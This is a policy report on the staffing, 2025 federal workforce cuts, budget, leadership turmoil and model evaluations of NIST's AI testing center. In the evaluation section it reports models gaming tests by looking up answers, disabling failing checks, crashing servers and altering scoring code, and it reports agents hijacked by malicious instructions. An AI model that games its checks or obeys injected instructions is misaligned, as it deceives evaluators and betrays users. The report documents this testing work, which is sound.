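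The center made its own appeal for experts on December 19, 2025, and *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) drew renewed attention to it the following March. NIST invited software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and cyber experts to fill in a short form. It needed them for the 17 tasks it counts in the AI Action Plan. The America First Policy Institute counts 15.

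Experts who filled in the form still had to wait for a vacancy and apply on USAJOBS if they wanted a federal job, so they could hear nothing for months. NIST has not published how many people responded or how many it hired. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, none of the center's six teams was hiring by September 30, 2026.

### Tours of duty

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the center should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty," FedScoop reported. The phrase usually means a few years of public service in the middle of a private career.

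There is a good argument for hiring frontier AI researchers on short-term appointments. Someone who has recently trained frontier models will know things that a career official cannot learn from published papers. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, so there is some value in regularly bringing in new people. A researcher may also accept a large pay cut for two years but not for twenty.

However, short tours mean constant recruitment. Suppose the center has 25 jobs, takes three months to fill each vacancy and needs another three months to train each new employee. If everyone stays for two years, each job will be vacant or held by a trainee for six of every 27 months. The center will lose the work of more than five people and have to hire about 11 a year. If everyone stays for four years, it will lose the work of about three people and have to hire about six a year.

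That calculation leaves out some losses. A tester who has worked on several generations of models learns which results look suspicious, which set-ups tend to fail, and whom to call at the companies and the NSA. The center could write down some of this, but it would lose much of it when she left.

Movement between the center and the companies also creates a conflict of interest that the rules on shares do not cover. A tester who hopes to join Anthropic in a year may hesitate to embarrass it, but she has to withdraw from matters involving the company only once she begins to discuss a job there. After she leaves, federal law permanently bars her from representing the company before the government on any specific matter she personally worked on. Former officials with basic pay above roughly $197,000 also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old department. She can still take the job and advise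 the company behind the scenes.

The center could reduce these problems by keeping permanent employees to maintain its tests, train newcomers and deal with other agencies, and using tours of duty to bring in people with recent experience at AI companies. LawAI also suggests sending some permanent federal technologists to companies for a year or two to update their skills. But these employees would learn from the companies they later had to test, so the center would need to choose the placements carefully.

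### What limits hiring most

Legal authority is probably the least important limit at present. NIST can hire AI specialists directly, pay bonuses, borrow experts from universities and appoint up to 15 people at salaries well above the normal federal maximum. Congress could improve these powers, but NIST could already do much more with them.

Speed matters more, especially when a candidate already has another offer. The center will lose some candidates if they have to wait three months, and many if they have to wait eight months for a clearance. But slow hiring only delays an appointment and doesn't prevent the center from eventually filling the job. NIST could avoid part of the delay with interim clearances and early ethics advice.

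Money appears to limit the size of the staff today. By IFP's figure for cost per employee, the center's appropriation pays for at most 28 people, about as many as it has. A fully committed budget would explain why all six teams had stopped hiring in September 2026. NIST has not given a reason, though, and the lack of a permanent leader could also have led it to postpone appointments.

A shortage of people willing to serve would become the main limit soon after the money arrived. The center would need to find 34 people for the positions in the 2027 request, and many of the best candidates would have to give up more than half their pay. It can offer them national security work and early access to models from several competing companies, which no single company can match. But ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, and publishing often matters a lot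 to researchers. The risk of dismissal in the first year also makes the jobs less attractive.

More money would also help with this problem by letting NIST raise its planned salaries and pay more bonuses. But if Congress does not approve the center's larger budget until the end of March 2027, NIST will have a little over four months to recruit the most senior experts before its authority to pay them up to $292,000 expires.

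## The federal workforce cuts of 2025

During 2025 the Trump administration cut the federal civilian workforce by about 10 percent. NIST lost about 17 percent of its staff (Zhang 2026, *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*). The center looked especially vulnerable because it had hired most of its people within the previous year or so. But dismissals made up only about a tenth of NIST's departures and seem to have spared its technical staff.

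### How the administration cut staff

The table shows the main measures and their effect on the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. The numbers come from GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) and cover January to June 2025.

| Measure | Began in 2025 | Whom it affected most | Commerce, January–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring freeze | January 20 | Job applicants and short-staffed offices | 951 people hired |
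| Deferred resignation | January 28 | Anyone willing to leave | 1,641 approved |
| Dismissal of probationary staff | February | Recent hires | 868 dismissed |
| Limit on replacing leavers | February 11 | Offices with high turnover | No separate figure |
| Early retirement | Spring | Long-serving staff | At least 882 |
| Formal layoffs | February 11 (order to prepare) | Staff with the least tenure | None |

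Trump froze civilian hiring on his first day back in office. Agencies could still fill jobs in national security, public safety and immigration enforcement, and OPM could exempt others. Commerce hired 846 people from January to March, many of whom had probably accepted their offers before the freeze. From April to June it hired 105, at most ten of them in professional occupations, which include scientists and engineers. The freeze was still in force in February 2026.

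The administration also ordered on February 11, 2025 that, after the freeze, an agency could generally hire only one person for every four who left. At that ratio, an office of 25 that lost eight people would shrink to 19. NIST could in principle protect one office by leaving more jobs empty in another.

OPM's deferred resignation program, offered in an email titled "Fork in the Road", gave federal employees full pay and benefits until September 30 if they agreed to resign. Most who accepted spent the intervening months on paid leave. About 154,000 people, or 7 percent of the federal workforce, left this way, according to Eos' *State of the Science Federal Workforce* (2026).

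NIST later offered early retirement and buyouts. Under the general rules, employees can retire early at 50 with 20 years of service, or at any age with 25 years. A buyout is usually worth up to $25,000. These offers were largely irrelevant to the center's own staff, few of whom could have served that long, but they appealed to experienced people elsewhere in NIST.

A formal layoff, which the government calls a reduction in force, eliminates jobs because of a reorganization or a lack of money or work. The agency has to rank employees for retention by type of appointment, veterans' preference, length of service and performance. Permanent staff who have finished probation rank above those who have not, and people on fixed-term appointments come last. Layoffs would therefore also have threatened a young office, but agencies carried out very few. In the first half of 2025, layoffs made up less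 than 1 percent of departures from the 23 large agencies that gave GAO data, while resignations and retirements made up about 77 percent.

Commerce relied on probationary dismissals far more than most departments did. It employed about 2 percent of the staff at those 23 agencies but carried out 19 percent of the probationary dismissals that GAO counted. The 19 percent figure may be somewhat inflated, because GAO could not tell how many dismissed employees later returned, and other agencies may have canceled more of their dismissals before reporting them.

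### Why a new office is easier to cut

New federal employees usually serve a probationary or trial period of one or two years. After that, an agency generally has to give notice, explain its reasons and consider a reply before dismissing someone for poor performance. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes over federal jobs. In early 2025, probationary employees could appeal only on a few grounds, such as dismissal for partisan reasons.

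A machine-learning researcher with 15 years in industry had the same weak protection from dismissal in her first year at NIST as a recent graduate. A colleague who had moved from another federal job might have been safer, because earlier government service can count toward probation.

In September 2024, about 16 percent of Commerce's employees were on probation, meaning they had not yet completed the service required for a final appointment. The AI Safety Institute was only 15 months old when the dismissals began, and Axios (2025) reported that most of its staff were still on probation. An order to dismiss everyone on probation would have removed about four people from an average Commerce office of 25, but more than half of the institute's staff.

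An administration could therefore gut a new office without singling it out. In February 2025, observers could not tell whether the administration wanted to close the institute or was just dismissing whoever was easiest to remove. A week before the plan became public, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The institute's staff were not invited to the summit.

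### What was planned at NIST and what happened

On February 19, 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described a plan to dismiss 497 people at NIST, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. The plan would also have removed 57 percent of the staff who managed incentives and 67 percent of those who worked on research programs under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor factories. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees received verbal notice that day, but that officials had not settled the final number.

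In *ARI Opposes Firing of NIST Staff*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie warned that the plan would probably cut the institute's staff by more than half.

On March 3, Commerce dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15 percent of the number planned. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. The AI Safety Institute's work was mainly technical, so it probably lost few people that day, if any. Descriptions of the institute as "gutted" date from February and refer to the planned cuts.

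It is unclear why the number fell so far. Commerce may have decided that it needed the technical staff, since other agencies had already begun calling back people whose work turned out to be important. A court ruling at the end of February may also have made the department more cautious.

Many more people left NIST voluntarily. Around the middle of 2025, NIST put its losses at about 420 employees. By the end of the year more than 700 had left, only about 80 of them through deferred resignation, according to Zhang, who notes that OPM's data may not yet have included everyone who took that offer. NIST completed no formal layoffs. Even if all 73 dismissals were permanent, dismissals and deferred resignations together made up only a little over a fifth of the departures. The rest left in other ways, such as ordinary resignation, retirement or the end of a fixed term.

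NIST had roughly 3,400 employees before the cuts. A 17 percent fall would leave about 2,800. Subtracting 700 departures and adding 70 new hires, the maximum consistent with Zhang's figures, gives nearly the same result.

The Information Technology Laboratory, which runs NIST's other main AI program, lost an even larger share of its staff. It lost about 89 people, almost a quarter, and had 289 at the start of 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

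That laboratory's Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and had lost more than 20 percent of them by about May, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Those who left included the division's chief, Matthew Scholl, who had been at NIST since 2004, and two group leaders, Tim Hall and David Ferraiolo. The division's cryptography team lost only one person. The departing staff worked outside the center but knew a great deal about testing whether systems are secure, which the center also has to do. With 20 to 30 people, the center depends on help from such colleagues.

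NIST's management was also in flux. That June, NIST (2025) presented a list of leadership changes covering seven people, six of them in acting posts, including the chief financial officer and chief lawyer. The agency also had an acting director. Some of this turnover would have happened under any new president. But the center relies on NIST's finance and legal offices to place contracts and review agreements with AI companies, and acting managers may be slower to approve anything unusual.

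The center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left on February 5, 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She had overseen its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left two weeks before the dismissal plan became public, so the dismissals cannot have caused her departure.

### What the courts decided

On February 27, 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to dismiss their staff. The ruling concerned a handful of agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Park Service, but not Commerce, which went ahead with its dismissals four days later. One dismissed employee complained that NIST seemed to think the ruling did not apply to it, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). OPM revised its guidance to say that it was not requiring dismissals,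 which left each agency legally responsible for them.

In mid-March, Judge William Alsup in California and a federal judge in Maryland temporarily halted the dismissals and ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate the workers. The Maryland order covered the Commerce Department. In April, the Supreme Court suspended the California order and a federal appeals court suspended the Maryland order. Commerce then dismissed many of the people it had reinstated.

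In his final ruling in September, Alsup found that OPM had acted unlawfully, but he did not order agencies to reinstate most of the dismissed employees, partly because so much time had passed. Zhang found that some people across the science agencies were dismissed and reinstated several times, while others stayed on leave until they could return to work in December. It is not clear how many of the 73 from NIST returned.

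The National Science Foundation was much faster to reinstate staff. It dismissed about a tenth of its workforce on February 18 and began reinstating some of those people within about a week, Zhang reported at the time. Speed matters for AI specialists because they can usually find another job quickly. If a court takes six months to rule in their favor, many will no longer want their old jobs.

### Technologists elsewhere in government

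The center also depends on technical staff at other agencies, many of which lost people. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* reports that the science agencies' combined workforce fell by 94,999 people, or 11.9 percent, between September 2024 and December 2025. The government as a whole lost more than 10,000 employees with STEM doctorates.

On March 1, 2025, the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of about 90 software engineers, designers and product managers who built digital services for other agencies. The administration called the team non-critical. A few days earlier, 21 employees of the former U.S. Digital Service, another team of technologists, had resigned in protest. Trump had turned their office into the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the group that pushed many of the cuts.

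The closure of 18F removed people who knew how to build software under federal rules on procurement, security and privacy. The center needs some of that knowledge when it sets up a secure system for testing a company's unreleased model. 18F was also evidence that the government could attract good engineers from industry, at least for a few years. It did not test frontier AI, so its closure did not directly reduce the government's ability to do so.

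The cuts also interrupted the Biden administration's AI talent surge. Its organizers planned to hire more than 500 people in the year to September 2025, according to Lawfare. The hiring freeze began less than halfway through that year. Many of the 250 or so people already hired would still have been on probation in February 2025, since the surge had started only 16 months before. There is no official count of how many stayed.

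The Energy Department approved deferred resignations equal to about a quarter of its workforce, according to GAO. The center relies on the department for expertise in nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies, but most scientists at the national laboratories work for contractors, so GAO's figures for federal employees do not include them. The department's own managers, who arrange and pay for much of the laboratories' work, are more likely to have left.

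### The autumn shutdown

From October 1 to November 12, 2025, much of the government suspended work because Congress had not passed a spending law. Commerce was among the departments without funding. Agencies without funding generally send staff home unless their work protects life or property or is funded another way.

The shutdown covered 29 working days. If the center had 25 staff and NIST sent them all home, the center lost about 725 days of work, as much as three people do in a year. The loss would be smaller if some staff kept working on urgent national security tests. Federal employees receive back pay after a shutdown, so the government saved almost nothing on their salaries. A developer that released a model in October would not have waited for the center to reopen.

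The administration used the shutdown to attempt the layoffs it had been planning since February. Zhang found that the Energy, Commerce, and Health and Human Services departments together issued about 1,300 layoff notices. A court temporarily blocked the layoffs, and Congress then barred them until February 13, 2026, in the stopgap funding law. An earlier court order had paused large layoffs at 22 agencies, but the Supreme Court suspended it. NIST's staff therefore spent most of 2025 expecting layoffs that never came, which probably persuaded some to look for other jobs.

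### The case for the cuts and the case against

The administration argued that the government was too large and too expensive. In an April 2025 order on probationary periods, Trump added that agencies often failed to use the trial period to remove weak performers, who then became hard to dismiss. Managers under both parties' administrations have made that complaint, and it has some merit, because the first year is the easiest time to correct a bad hiring decision. But the plan for NIST, as Axios described it, would have removed every probationary employee regardless of performance.

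NIST ended 2025 with about 580 fewer people. If each cost $203,000 a year in pay and benefits, the amount NIST expects for its new AI jobs, the saving would be about $118 million a year. The true figure may be lower because many of the people who left probably earned less than that. Taxpayers did not get this money back. Excluding one-off local projects, Congress gave NIST slightly more for fiscal 2026 than it had in 2025, although it cut the laboratories by $13 million, so NIST could spend the salary savings on other things.

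Some evidence also suggests that NIST could do more with fewer people. Its backlog in checking whether commercial encryption products meet federal standards fell from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026. David Hawes, who manages the program, told an advisory board that his team had made this progress "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would have been shorter without those losses. His explanation is plausible, because the team was already automating reviews that had once required junior staff to read hundreds of pages.

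Kevin Stine, who directs the Information Technology Laboratory, told the same meeting that the losses had forced managers to set priorities and that emerging technologies would come first. This may have helped AI testing, because when an agency has to choose which programs to protect, the center is better off than an office whose work the White House cares less about.

Critics objected most to the loss of experience. Jim Secreto, a former deputy chief of staff to Biden's Commerce Secretary, argued that even an administration with different policies needed nonpartisan technical staff to carry them out. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, expected NIST to produce less research that companies could use. According to the hawkish think tank FDD (2025), members of Congress feared the layoffs would also harm nearby universities that train NIST's future staff. Most of these were predictions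 from the first half of 2025, before anyone could measure the effect on NIST's work.

There is better evidence of waste at the Education Department, which rushed to shrink its research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, then had to rehire researchers and restore contracts. *Rehired researchers, restored contracts* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO found the reversals affected millions of dollars of public money. NIST dismissed far fewer people than it had reportedly planned to, so it may have avoided the worst of this waste.

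CBPP, a left-leaning think tank that studies the federal budget, argues that under the deferred resignation program the administration paid people to leave with money Congress had provided to run programs, and that this was likely unlawful in many cases. At NIST the sums would have been fairly small, because only about 80 people took part.

### How much the cuts affected the center

There is no reliable count of the center's staff in January 2025 to compare with the later estimate of 20 to 30. Its appropriation stayed flat throughout, so the center would be small even without the 2025 cuts. The departures that ABC News mentioned in November 2026 followed months of turmoil over the center's leadership, so they are weak evidence about the effect of cuts made more than a year earlier.

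The hiring freeze is a more likely cause of harm than the dismissals. It could explain why NIST's AI program as a whole ended fiscal 2025 with unfilled jobs and uncommitted money, but NIST might have been slow to fill new jobs in any year.

The dismissals may harm recruitment for longer, because candidates have seen that the courts gave little practical help to the probationary employees who were dismissed.

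### Hiring in 2026

The administration became more willing to hire in 2026. Its fiscal 2027 budget projected a net gain of about 3,000 federal employees, compared with the more than 300,000 who left during Trump's first year back in office, according to Washington Technology's *See where Trump is looking to make staffing cuts next year* (2026).

AI did better than most fields. NIST expected its AI program to grow 22 percent, from 67 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025 to 82 in 2026, even though the agency had just lost a sixth of its staff. By December 2025, while the general hiring freeze was still in force, the center was advertising new technical jobs open to any qualified citizen. NIST has not reported how many of the people it lost in 2025 came back. Axios had predicted in March of that year that technologists might prefer the private sector to another government job.

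If Congress approves the 34 positions in the 2027 request and NIST fills them within a year, more than half of the center's staff will again be on probation.

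## Evaluations completed, and work done with outside help

The center has only 20 to 30 employees but had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some of those models were still unreleased. NIST has published reports on only a few of the evaluations, and these are mostly about Chinese models. The report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is detailed enough to follow most of the work from start to finish.

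### How the center tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The center finished its assessment 14 working days later, on July 8, and published the findings on July 17 (CAISI, 2026).

The center did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, because anyone can download an open-weight model. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the model from the Hugging Face website and ran it on the center's own cloud servers. Using Z.ai's online service instead could have given different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards, and the center would have had to send the company its private test questions.

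Staff ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its users. They then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that neither the compression nor a wrong setting had weakened the model. Such checks take skilled people, and small details can affect the results. The model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without an answer format supplied by Z.ai.

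The center measured the model's abilities with nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. Some benchmarks no longer separate the best models, and developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The center built one of the benchmarks, PortBench, and keeps it private, which prevents such training. A model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and the center runs hidden tests on the result. Building tests like this probably takes more staff time than anything else, but the center can reuse them. It had already used PortBench that April to test another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026).

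For hacking and programming tasks, a model also needs scaffolding to run its commands. The center mostly used a ready-made agent from Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. Staff also had to rebuild ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon researchers, to work with Inspect. In ExploitBench, a model attacks known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

Once the tests are running, the main expense is computing. The center limits this expense by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so the center counts output in full, new input at 23 percent and total input at 2 percent. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and processes 10 million input tokens in total uses 492,000 "weighted" tokens. The cap was 500,000 weighted tokens for each task in SWE-bench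 Verified, a public set of real software bugs. It was one million for each task in PortBench and in CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hacking puzzles.

One run of such a test can be cheap. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro. At that price, running a model that used its full allowance on all 285 puzzles would cost about $990, less than one working day of a federal specialist at IFP's rate. Repeated attempts, more expensive models and longer tasks all raise the cost. In the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers allowed the Chinese model Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts to take over a simulated company network.

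The table shows percentage scores from the GLM-5.2 assessment on six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking browser flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
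| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models in science and mathematics but fell far behind on PortBench and in hacking. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

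The center also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working attack. Users who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its safeguards.

The center built an AI tool that searches the transcripts of its past tests for cheating, and NIST described the results in its December 2025 post on cheating. Models had looked up solutions online, fetched newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix, and disabled checks that their own code would have failed. In the center's version of CVE-Bench, a model is supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but some crashed the server instead. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8 percent of the transcripts from that test, compared with about 0.3 percent for each of two other benchmarks. Staff then have to close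 the loopholes in the tests.

To rank the models, the center uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of results. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The center converts ability to a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

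By this method, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

The rankings are better for comparing models than for finding the most a model can do. Giving every model the same basic agent and token limits makes the comparison fair, but a model might do better with a set-up designed for it. The center acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Small differences also deserve caution, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in this assessment and 24 percent in the joint report with Britain about two weeks later.

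### Other published work and the pace of releases

The table lists the center's main publications. It leaves out partnership announcements and shorter posts.

| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Joint pre-release test with Britain of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| December 2024 | Joint pre-release test with Britain of OpenAI's o1 |
| January 2025 | Experiments on hijacking AI agents |
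| September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models |
| December 2025 | Research post on cheating; evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Early 2026 | Draft guide to automated evaluations; reports on statistics and on monitoring models after release |
| February 2026 | Launch of the AI Agent Standards Initiative |
| May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2; joint test with Britain of Kimi K3 |
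| November 2026 | Draft guide to measuring uplift |

The September 2025 report compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. NIST reported that Lutnick presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates", and this could make readers suspect that the center had chosen tests to suit him. The center guarded against that in its DeepSeek V4 evaluation by committing to its benchmarks in advance. It also published a result unfavorable to American companies, that V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

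CAISI also tests Chinese models for censorship. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points in the test when the questions were in Chinese, and 7 percent when they were in English.

The AI Agent Standards Initiative is largely still in progress. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST promises support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The center's related request for advice on agent security drew about 400 submissions, which its small staff had to read.

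If the center began counting in August 2024, when it signed its first testing agreements, its 40 evaluations average about two a month. NIST has not said what counts as one evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic released at least seven major models between December 2025 and early July 2026: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and three versions of Claude Opus. That is about one a month, so the center could have tested all of them and a few from other companies.

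The center published its work much more slowly. In fiscal 2026, it released four reports on particular models, all of which were Chinese. The reports include scores for American models only for comparison.

The findings also go out of date quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the day before the GLM-5.2 report came out. By late August Z.ai had further trained GLM-5.2 into a successor, GLM-5.3, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. With so few people, the center has to choose between a quick report and a thorough one. It and Britain's institute published their Kimi K3 results only a week after the model's release, but to do so they tested only hacking and based the overall hacking score on a single benchmark.

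### What the center borrows

The center relies on the Energy Department and the other members of the TRAINS task force for knowledge of weapons. Their staff can take part in its tests and comment on them. The center can usually tell whether a model answers a dangerous question, but it may need their help to tell whether the answer would work. Its published biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate. The center cannot publish anything these agencies must keep classified.

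AI companies supply the center with unreleased models, often with their safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the center in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, but Meta is not a partner.

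The companies can also withdraw this access. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, and two colleagues point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements. The center therefore has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. That may be part of why NIST's list of the center's work up to mid-2026 includes no separate report on an American model after the two joint tests of 2024.

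Outside partners help build tests. The DualChem chemistry benchmark came from a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner. The center chose chemistry as the subject and provided expertise on the risks, while Scale AI had the staff to write good tests. Experts assembled 600 questions about chemistry that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. FedScoop reported that Scale then tested about 30 models. The models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 percent. They usually answered even when they recognized that a question could be dangerous.

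The center would have struggled to produce DualChem with its own staff. But the first benchmark came 20 months after the partnership was announced, and Scale has commercial interests in the field. It sells testing services to companies and governments, and Meta bought 49 percent of it in 2025. The center needs to know enough chemistry and statistics to spot a weak question or a scoring method that favors one developer.

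Britain's institute provides the center with Inspect, simulated networks for hacking tests and a second team of testers. The center could keep using its copy of Inspect if Britain stopped developing it, because the code is public, but the networks and testers would be harder to replace.

The center has research or data agreements with several organizations, including the think tank RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon University and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. These agreements can give the center access to private benchmarks and data. METR and Scale had caught models cheating before the center published its own findings. NIST cites METR's discovery that models were altering the code that scored them, and Scale's finding that blocking access to Hugging Face, where many test answers were available, lowered scores by about 15 percent. But METR chooses its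 own research questions and also needs AI companies' permission to test their unreleased models, so relying on METR would not make the center independent of those companies.

### The case for private or industry-run testing

Some people in the industry would like a private body to take on much more of this work. In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed one that would test models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that is funded by the American brokerage firms it oversees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first, but would later have to do so before releasing them in the United States.

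By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, but without the federal oversight they had originally wanted (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided what enforcement powers it would have.

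A body like this could pay market salaries, hire outside federal rules and buy computing without waiting for Congress. It might also be harder for a president to control. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator under the White House. The halt in the center's publications somewhat supports that argument.

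But the companies would be paying for judgments about their own products. Nguyen and his colleagues compare this to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by giving public representatives a majority on its board, although those representatives can develop conflicts of interest too. Nguyen's group would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) also accepts a narrow role for self-regulation, but not as a replacement for public oversight.

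The DeepSeek V4 evaluation shows why someone should check developers' results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on the center's benchmarks it was about eight months behind. A competent nonprofit could have discovered that too, so the example supports independent testing in general more than federal testing.

There are better reasons to keep federal testers. A private body would not normally have the government's classified knowledge of weapons, and its access to every leading company's unreleased models would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. It would also have little influence over Chinese developers, and all four of the center's fiscal 2026 reports covered their models.

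Officials also need staff who can tell whether a private evaluation is sound. Someone who has never run an evaluation might not think to ask about the answer format or the token limit, both of which can change a score. Even Scale, which is eager to build tests in other fields and would benefit from more outsourcing, says the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

Federal testing needs outside scrutiny too. The White House had not released its voluntary testing framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Jake Taylor, who set up the center and now runs an AI company, calls for public, standardized testing tools in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). Outsiders could use such tools to check both government and private evaluators, although some test questions would have to stay secret so that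 developers could not train on them.

Checking other people's tests takes fewer staff than running every test. The center could leave routine tests to private evaluators, repeat a sample of them with its own hidden questions, and concentrate its own testing on weapons and foreign models. It might then need far fewer than the 184 people in IFP's full plan, but it would still need staff who can run difficult evaluations themselves.

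The three companies have not decided whether their new body would run tests. Some members of their working group doubt that the center has enough resources and want to add to its tests rather than replace them, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information. The candidates for scientific adviser included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises the center. An industry body could add money and computing quickly, but it would compete with the center for some of the same experts.

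## Directors, reporting lines and the halt in publication

A testing center needs someone with the authority to choose what it tests, approve its hires, settle terms with AI companies and release its results. In 2026 the center had two directors in quick succession, then an acting director who already ran all of NIST. During the same months, White House officials took over some of these decisions. The center's $10 million appropriation stayed the same, but its staff had less say over how to use it.

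### Three directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), citing the Washington Post's anonymous sources, reports that he started on Monday, April 20, and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday. MeriTalk, also citing the Post, reports that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the administration had labeled the company a supply chain risk.

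Commerce gave a different account. A department official said only that Commerce had decided to move in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. In this account, the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. The Post's account fits the timing better, because Fall was already a senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce and the department could have chosen him before Burns started if it simply preferred him.

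Burns had recent experience inside frontier companies, and people with that background are the hardest for the center to recruit. His removal also gives other Anthropic researchers a reason to doubt that they would last at the center.

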